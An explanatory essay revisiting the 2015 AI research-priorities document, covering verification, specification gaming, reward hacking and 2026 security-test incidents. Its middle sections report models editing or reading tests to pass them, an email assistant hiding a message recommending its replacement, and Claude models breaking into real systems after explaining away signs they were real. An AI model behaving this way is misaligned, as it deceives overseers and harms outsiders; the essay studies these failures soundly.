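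Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners that can only write proofs of limited length, so limiting computing power does not avoid the problems the theorem raises. He also showed that programs that can read each other's code could use the theorem to establish cooperation.

Probability looked more promising. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, described a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. The paper compared the probabilities to prices in a betting market, and required that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited sum. A reasoner that uses this procedure comes to trust its own future beliefs. If it learned that it would later be 90% confident of a statement, it would be roughly that confident now. It can trust itself in this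 way without contradiction because 90% confidence is not a proof. The procedure is far too slow for real problems, and these properties are only guaranteed in the long run.

It also forms beliefs without choosing actions. Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but adds that Armstrong had no positive result. Demski sketched basic positive results for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, keeps the proofs but drops the blanket trust, proposing that a self-modifying program be required to supply a proof with every modification. As long as the part that checks the proofs stays fixed, no version has to establish that the next one reasons soundly.

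The 2015 document left open whether anyone could overcome the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. The later work shows that the obstacle is specific to agents that require certainty, and no widely used AI system does. Companies decide whether to replace a model with its successor by testing the successor, which avoids the obstacle but doesn't provide the guarantee that was the document's goal.

### AI-written proofs about ordinary software

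Progress on conventional software has been much faster, largely because AI systems can now write the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that this task suits language models unusually well because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the model or read what it wrote.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days with the help of AI agents. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 per line of the kernel. It covers the compiled program down to the individual steps of the processor, including interrupts and power failures. They set the overall plan and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found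 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the processor, so even a proof's assumptions can contain mistakes.

Their main theorem is about what appears on the screen. If a user types the command "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" and error messages from a permitted list. The theorem does not require any output, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. As a simple check, Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest running the system and watching it print. The theorem also does not rule out one program leaking data to another.

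In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem extended this kind of work from one kernel to many existing programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

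The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which feeds a program many random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into theorems and proved that, for every input up to 64 megabytes, the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs do not show that the program computes the right answer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees hold for 239 specified entry points into the libraries and within a model of the processor and operating system.

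This is very close to the verified low-level software that the document asked for. The effort needed to write proofs was the main barrier in 2015, and it has fallen sharply. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a verification firm and have an interest in saying so, but some evidence supports them. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* described vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. Cryspen disputed the criticism and published an essay on the strengths and limits of the method.

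### Proofs about what a learned model will do

None of the proofs Claude wrote about the 123 libraries covers Claude itself. A verified kernel can run a language model without crashing, but the model can still give dangerous advice. Researchers can prove much less about the model's own behaviour.

Researchers most often prove that a neural network is locally robust, meaning that small changes to one given input do not change the output. One method follows ranges of values through the network. If a pixel's brightness lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and the first layer multiplies it by 2, the result lies between 0.98 and 1.02. The method then calculates the ranges for each later layer in the same way. If "stop sign" scores above every other label throughout the final ranges, no change of that size can alter the answer. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so in large networks they often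 end up too wide to prove robustness. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned overview from Delegation Risk Framework, says such methods can handle up to about a million neurons in specialised cases. Even a successful proof only covers small changes to one picture, and it does not establish that the picture shows a stop sign.

Tegmark has proposed extracting the learned behaviour from a network before verifying it. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described an automated method that studies a network trained to add numbers, writes an ordinary program that does the same, and proves the program correct for all numbers. This turns a hard problem about a learned model into an easier one about software. He called the case a toy example, and the method requires a compact program to extract, which is doubtful for a task like giving good medical advice.

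Russell and Tegmark returned to the larger problem in 2024 as co-authors of a proposal for "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would equip an AI system with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit.

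The proposal takes up the document's 2015 request for a theory connecting formal specifications to physical events. It does not require understanding how the network works internally, since the verifier can check each output before the system acts on it. Dalrymple and colleagues argued that testing could not substitute for this kind of verification. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

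The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and the document gave a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With invented values of ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the formula guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety, even though the model is right at least 99.9% of the time at each step.

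In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson focused his criticism on this gap. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, and the proofs did not cover the rest. He was especially doubtful about proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. In 2022 the leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

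A commenter under Dickson's post objected that he had attacked a broader claim than the actual proposal, which was for machines that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens. The objection seems right for pathogens on a list, but it doesn't help with new ones, which are what people fear most from a very capable AI system.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They wrote that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also suggested allowing for a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. But a set wide enough to include everything people might do could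 make almost any useful action impossible to approve. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, asked how anyone would construct such a set for human psychology.

Dalrymple ran a British government programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025 ARIA (2025) announced that it would no longer select a team for the machine-learning part and would broaden its mathematical tools to cover software and hardware verification. The revised plan, set out in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, is for "fleets of AI agents" to produce formally verified products, and the programme now focuses on cybersecurity.

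## What did it mean by validity?

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* gives verification theorems the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". Validity concerns what can still go wrong when the theorem is true.

Suppose the makers of a heating system have proved that it keeps the thermometer reading between 19 and 21 degrees (ψ), provided that the outside temperature stays above −10 and the thermometer hangs in the living room (φ). The owners can still end up unhappy:

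- The outside temperature falls to −25, the boiler cannot keep up, and the reading drops to 15. Because φ is false, ψ fails as well.
- Somebody moves the thermometer to a cold hallway. The system now keeps the hallway at 20 degrees and the living room at 28. It satisfies ψ, but the result is bad because φ is false.
- Both φ and ψ hold, and the system heats an empty house all winter. The requirement itself was wrong, since the owners wanted warmth only when they were at home.

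No proof can rule out a wrong requirement. To prove that satisfying ψ leads to good results, an engineer would need a formal definition of "good results". Even if the engineer had one and proved that ψ implies it, someone would still have to ask whether that definition was right. At some point a person has to compare a formula with what people want, which can't be done by proof. Engineers can still test a specification by looking for absurd behaviour that satisfies it, which finds mistakes but doesn't show that none are left. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark noted that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code.

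The document therefore treated the choice of ψ as partly an ethical question, to be settled separately for each application. It cited the ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who argued that it matters how much computation a moral standard requires. A rule that takes a minute to apply is useless to a car that has half a second to brake, so its designers may need a cruder one. The January version also suggested programming techniques for machine ethics, such as reasoning from past cases, but the published version left them out.

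### The vacuum cleaner that makes its own work

The document's example of a wrong requirement is telling a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container onto the floor, its best strategy is to dump and collect the same dirt again and again.

Suppose a room contains ten units of dirt, and a robot earns a point for each unit it collects. Collecting a unit takes one step, emptying the container takes one step, and the robot runs for 120 steps. A robot that cleans the room and then stops scores 10 points in ten steps. A robot that dumps the dirt and collects it again needs 11 steps per round. It completes ten rounds in 110 steps, earning 100 points, and collects another ten units in the last ten steps, for a total of 110.

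Now suppose the robot instead loses, after every step, a point for each unit of dirt on the floor. The honest cleaner loses 9 points after the first step, 8 after the second and so on, 45 in all, and nothing after that. The other robot loses the same 45 points in each round, plus 10 for the step when it empties the container. It loses 550 points over ten rounds and another 45 in the last ten steps.

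| Strategy | Score for dirt collected | Score for a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Collect once and stop | 10 | −45 |
| Dump and collect again | 110 | −595 |

Rewarding a clean floor removes the incentive to dump, but the timing of the measurement also matters. Both robots leave the floor clean after step 120, so a designer who inspected the room only at the end would score them equally.

Russell and Norvig had already used the example in *Artificial Intelligence* (1995). They described an agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning, and warned that "you often get what you ask for". They explained that a designer might choose the bad measure because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. Requiring a clean floor is better but also has loopholes, since a robot could keep the floor spotless by locking the family out.

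### Learned concepts in new settings

One topic in the long-term half of the document is how concepts a system learned from examples carry over to situations unlike those examples.

Suppose a system learns the concept "alive" from hospital records in which every living patient both breathes and has a working brain. The records can't be used to tell which of the two matters. If a patient is on a ventilator and their brain has stopped working, the system's answer depends on which feature it happened to learn in training. Doctors and lawyers had to settle the same question when ventilators came into use, but they knew they were facing a new case.

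Russell, Dewey and Tegmark hoped that if a system could learn some human concepts reliably, engineers could use those concepts to define its tasks and limits. They wrote that little work existed on this, and cited only a workshop paper by Tegmark.

### Open problems in reasoning and decision

The document also recommended work on the theory of how an agent should reason and choose, and mentioned four problems. Many of its references on this topic came from MIRI.

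An agent with limited computing power has to decide how long to think. An ambulance dispatcher who spends two more minutes planning to save one minute of driving has made a worse decision, even though the route is better. Horvitz and Russell had both worked on this problem in the 1980s and 1990s.

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. Textbook theory instead treats an agent like the player of a video game, who sits outside the game and cannot be hurt by it. A real agent runs on a computer that can overheat, and somebody can change its program. The agent's model of the world has to include that computer and also fit inside it.

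Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent already knows. The trillion-and-first digit of π is fixed, so standard probability theory gives each possible value a probability of 0 or 1. An agent that hasn't calculated it would do better to give each value a probability of one in ten. MIRI's later paper on logical induction addressed this problem.

Correlated agents make decisions that depend on each other without communicating. Suppose two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both refuse, they get 1 each. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Refusing scores higher whatever the other copy does, so an agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will refuse. But identical programs in identical situations make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 points each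 or 1 point each, and cooperating is better.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought that solving these problems might make very capable systems more reliable and predictable. They gave no example of harm from leaving the problems unsolved, and the connection to validity is less direct here than in the vacuum cleaner example. Companies have since built very capable language models without a settled answer to any of the four problems.

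### Why not write the values down?

The designers of a system that acts in many areas of life would have to state what people want in each of them. The document compares this to turning a body of law into a utility function, which is a formula that scores every outcome. Even a literal translation was far beyond anyone's ability in 2015, and it would have worked badly because legislators expect people with ordinary values to interpret the law case by case. For example, a park may ban vehicles without listing any exceptions, but people understand that the ban does not apply to an ambulance answering a call.

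Reinforcement learning avoids the need for a full list by giving a system a numerical reward and strengthening whatever behaviour earned a high one. The document warned that a sophisticated agent might manipulate its reward signal or take control of it. The effect is like Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

Suppose a camera measures how clean the floor is and reads a black image as spotless. A robot could then earn a perfect score by covering the lens. Its score would be inaccurate, unlike that of the dumping robot, which does collect 110 units. Rewording the requirement can't fully solve this kind of tampering, because any reward has to reach the robot through some physical channel.

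### Inverse reinforcement learning

The priorities document suggested that systems might learn values while running, and named inverse reinforcement learning as a possible method. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), started from behaviour, assumed it was the best possible, and looked for the reward that would explain it.

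Here is a small invented case, in which a robot watches a woman walk to work.

1. The robot lists her options and where they lead. She can take the main road in 10 minutes or go through a park in 14.
2. It picks a family of possible rewards. Say each minute costs her one point, and walking through the park is worth p points, with p unknown.
3. It assumes that she chooses the option with the most reward. She takes the park, so p − 14 is at least −10, and p is at least 4.
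4. It adds more observations. After a flood the park route takes 18 minutes and she takes the road, so p − 18 is at most −10, and p is at most 8.
5. It applies the result somewhere new. In another town, the park route takes 12 minutes and the road 9. With p at least 4, the park is worth at least −8 and the road −9, so the robot recommends the park.

A robot that had only copied her route would be no help in the other town. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a main advantage of the method is that a reward sums up preferences briefly and remains a useful guide when circumstances change a little.

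Usually, many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the second step had not set the penalty for each minute, a reward of zero for everything would also have fitted, since it makes every choice equally good. Researchers therefore add a rule for picking one candidate. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform almost as well as the expert it watches, judged by the expert's own reward, even if it never identifies that reward. That guarantee is enough for repeating the expert's task, but it does not cover situations where the candidate rewards favour different choices.

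People also make mistakes, so a common approach is to assume that they usually choose the better option, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in reward. If p is 6, the original park route is 2 points better than the road, and the model predicts that the woman takes it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. An occasional walk along the road then doesn't distort the estimate.

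Consistent mistakes are harder to allow for. A robot watching a man lose money at a casino every Friday might conclude that he enjoys losing. The document noted that other approaches could make different assumptions about how the observed person thinks. Inverse reinforcement learning removes the need to write ψ by hand, but it adds to φ an assumption about human behaviour that may be false.

### A robot that knows it is being taught

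Russell and three Berkeley colleagues soon revised the method in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They pointed out that a robot which learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. They also objected to treating the robot as a silent observer, because making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody to make it. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare beans are, and lets the learner try.

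They described the problem as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human likes staples very slightly better.

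- If she does what is best for her at that moment, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes only that θ is below one half, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. They are worth 45.9 to her, and the total is 46.92.
- If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each. These are worth 50, and the total is 51.

By giving up 0.02, she gains about 4. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), while an expert who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated robots on a grid with 500 random sets of preferences, and the robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones.

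The best strategies in this game assume that human and robot can coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called infeasible in practice. Finding these strategies also required a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced that computation exponentially and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

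### Training from human feedback

AI companies adopted a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that the scores predict these choices. They usually use the same formula as in the walk-to-work example. If one answer scores 2 points more than the other, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. Finally, the engineers train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

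Training a reward model on people's comparisons of answers resembles inverse reinforcement learning. Both infer what people want from their choices, but here the choices are opinions about answers rather than actions in the world. The reward model is only an estimate, so Goodhart's law applies to it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Language models trained with it learned to mention them, OpenAI used their answers to train further models, and several models ended up constantly mentioning goblins. That was harmless and easy to notice, but a reward model that favours flattery or confident errors is harder to catch, because the people comparing the answers may also prefer those that contain them.

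Companies later added training on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems and code that has to pass tests. This removes the fallible human judge, but the requirement becomes very literal. For code, it is to make the tests pass.

### How often do models game their objectives?

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this by changing the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed must have cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set taken from real software projects, but only 2.9% in a similar set of short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

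The behaviour also occurs outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of them without code. In one, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant with a better product. They checked whether the assistant hid this message more often than one giving the same advice about a different product. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least sometimes.

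They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits the fact that much of this training uses code. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a similar gap between two DeepSeek models that share the same initial training. The one trained mainly on examples took forbidden shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, and the one trained by reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap.

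More reward-based training does not necessarily teach a model what its designers meant. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models on simple grid games with a reward the model could see and a safety score it could not. Models often earned a high reward but a low safety score. Further reinforcement learning didn't fix this in models of up to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before they had tried the safe one.

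Clearer instructions help, though not reliably. In one of Zhong and colleagues' puzzle sets, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when it was prompted to stop and report any faulty test. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, left the solution and tests for each of 89 tasks in a folder and recorded which models opened them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs with no warning, in 15.9% after a general warning against unintended shortcuts, and never when told not to open files with solutions or tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often after the general warning (59.8% of runs, up from 47.7%), and still did so in 16.3% of runs when explicitly told not to read the folder. The general warning is the realistic case, since a designer can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet.

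Opening the folder wasn't always deceitful. In one run without a warning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it.

A model's cheating rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four recent models on two benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but none exceeded 2% on EvilGenie. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports rates of 30.5% on general research steps and 2.9% on more specialised tasks for the same 17 models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 20 coding tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. That conclusion is too broad, because the newer Opus 5 was one of the four models that cheated so often on ImpossibleBench.

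The problem also doesn't clearly grow or shrink as models become more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found no such trend in its cybersecurity tests. Every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

Gaming also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the length of the software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

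### When the assumption was false

Incidents in 2026 show what can happen when φ is false. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The model's task in each test was to find hidden text in a fictional company's network. The model was told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible, so an attack that would have been acceptable in a simulation harmed outsiders.

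Anthropic does not relate the incidents to the form of theorem in the 2015 document, and nobody had proved anything about these models. The comparison is still useful because the test designers had relied on an assumption about the environment to make the task safe. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

But the false assumption does not fully explain what the models did. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. After a longer investigation, it also faulted their judgement, citing biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that its surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

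The clearest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of it, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real in its written reasoning. Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point in the incident, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it carried on about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and the model still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those runs.

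If the model had simply been misinformed, better evidence should have changed its behaviour sooner. Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in another incident. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

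Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it suspects that learning to game rewards in training made some models more likely to cross boundaries. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flawed rewards. In a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI models on the AI company Hugging Face, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did.

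## What did it ask of security and control?

The security section of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* starts with attacks on AI systems, whereas in the 2026 incidents AI models broke into other people's systems. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark expected that as AI took on more critical jobs, it would make up a larger share of what attackers could target. They also thought attackers would probably use AI themselves.

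### Short-term security

The 2015 research priorities document first called for software and hardware with fewer exploitable bugs, a goal that overlaps with verification. Its example is SAFE, a project of the US military research agency DARPA. SAFE's hardware attaches a tag to each piece of data and checks rules about the tags before each operation.

Such rules could have stopped Heartbleed, a bug in encryption software discovered in 2014. One computer could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server returned the message followed by whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords. If the message and the data next to it carry different tags, the hardware can stop the read at the boundary. The document also mentions the "Bash" bug of the same year, in which a program ran text that it should have treated as data. Memory boundaries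 don't prevent that, but a tag marking text as coming from outside could. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark accepted that some flaws would remain, and suggested using such systems first where safety justified the cost.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also called for machine learning to help defenders detect intrusions, analyse malware and find exploitable code. An intrusion detector typically learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. A detector that catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones would raise about 10 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Either someone checks every alarm, or the software responds automatically and makes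 thousands of mistakes a day.

As AI systems exchanged more data, they would also have to decide which other systems to trust. The document suggests research on reputation, in which a system scores others on their past accuracy. In one simple scheme, a sensor's score is (correct reports + 1) / (all reports + 2). A sensor with two reports, both correct, scores 0.75, while one with 95 correct out of 100 scores 0.94 because its record is much longer. Such scores catch faulty sensors better than hostile ones, because an attacker can report correctly for months and then lie once.

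### The missing attack

Neither version of the document mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a learned model give a wrong answer. No reference in either version is about them, out of 95 in the January version and 85 in the published one.

In December 2013, before the document appeared, Christian Szegedy of Google and six colleagues showed that they could alter a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people saw no difference, yet a leading neural network labelled it an ostrich. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained how many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01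 × 0.05 = 5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.05, a hundred times less. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still be fooled by an attacker.

The document's definition of security covers this attack, since whoever alters the picture is an unauthorised person manipulating the system. But in its examples, machine learning is a tool for defenders, and the part to protect is the computer it runs on. The network would still label the picture an ostrich even if the hardware were flawless. None of the three authors worked mainly on deep learning, which may explain the gap, and in 2014 the effect could still pass for a curiosity of image recognition. It turned out to matter a great deal, because language models have a similar weakness and may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or an email.

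### Containers

In the document's long-term half, the attacker may be the AI system itself. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that if nobody had solved validity and control, it might be useful to build "containers" for systems that could do harm in a less restricted setting. A container limits what a system can reach, so that people can study the system without having to trust it. The container can't be perfectly sealed if the system is to be useful, because people act on the system's answers.

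If a general solution to containment proves too hard, the document suggests designing each system and its container together, so that the container suits that system's strengths and weaknesses. It also recommends tools that flag unusual behaviour and tools that search for exploitable flaws. FLI's longer survey covers containment in more detail.

The failures of 2026 were more mundane than one might expect from this research agenda. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, the internet connection was open by mistake, and better theory about containers would not have closed it.

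### Do attackers or defenders have the advantage?

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that it was unclear whether AI would make security easier or harder in the long run. Systems would become more complex, and AI-based attacks might be extremely effective. But machine learning and more reliable low-level software might make well-protected systems much harder to break into than those of 2015. They wrote that the conflict seemed to favour defenders "from a cryptographic perspective".

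"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" says the conflict between attackers and defenders appears to favor defenders "from a cryptographic perspective." It doesn't explain the phrase, but in cryptography the defender certainly has far less work to do than the attacker. Adding one bit to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the owner. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about ten billion billion years. Attackers therefore rarely try, and instead look for a stolen password, an unpatched program or a careless configuration, where defenders have no comparable advantage.

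AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported at the time that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the hardest of these networks in every completed run. The designers had not deliberately built a weak route into it.

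Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for a while.

The network had automatic controls, but no security team was watching it or responding, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection or done lasting damage. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and that the network was smaller than most corporate ones. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Even so, AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

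The missing defenders matter because the document's guess was about a contest between attackers and defenders. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can currently make more use of AI. An attack either works or doesn't, so an automated attacker can detect when it has succeeded. Defenders often have no such signal, and a mistaken defensive action can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action. The intrusion detector, with its 10,000 false alarms a day, presents the same difficulty.

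AI has helped defenders too. In a two-week exercise, AISI used leading models to search its own cloud systems and fixed several real problems they found, including one that let malicious users impersonate others. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). When that article appeared in early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, none of which involved new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

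On this evidence, AI was helping attackers more than defenders at the end of 2026. But attackers mostly used old, fixable weaknesses, so the long-run guess could still prove right. Defenders can use the same models as attackers to search their own software for flaws before releasing it, and each flaw they fix is gone for every attacker. Machine-checked proofs, now much easier to produce, can rule out whole classes of flaws. But people have to install the fixes, and attackers may find a flaw in old software on the day its fix is released. The outcome may depend more on how quickly organisations update their systems than on cryptography.

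The document's practical advice does not depend on whether defenders have the advantage. Research on defence is productive if they do and urgent if they don't.

### Human control of cars and weapons

The brief short-term section on control concerns safety-critical systems, especially vehicles and weapons, where people may want to keep "some form of meaningful human control". The document names two arrangements. With a person in the loop, in the usual sense of the phrase, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in.

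Letting an operator approve or cancel a shot does not guarantee much control. If a missile-defence system has to fire within four seconds and its operator needs six to understand the screen, the operator can only guess. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that any arrangement would need technical work to keep human control meaningful, but they did not define "meaningful".

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" presents self-driving cars as a good place to study how control passes between machine and person. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its driver, who has been reading, needs eight seconds to take over safely, during which the car covers 240 metres. If its sensors can detect an obstacle only 150 metres ahead, the warning comes three seconds too late. The car has to slow down before it detects the obstacle or be able to stop without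 the driver.

The document also suggests research on dividing tasks between people and computers, so that people use their judgement on the decisions where it is most valuable. These can be decisions the machine rarely gets wrong, if the mistakes are expensive. For example, suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions a day and a supervisor can check 100 of them. Of these decisions, 900 are small, each with a 10% chance of a $20 mistake, and 100 are large, each with a 1% chance of a $5,000 mistake. Checking a small decision saves $2 on average and checking a large one saves $50, so the supervisor should check the large ones.

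### A reason to resist

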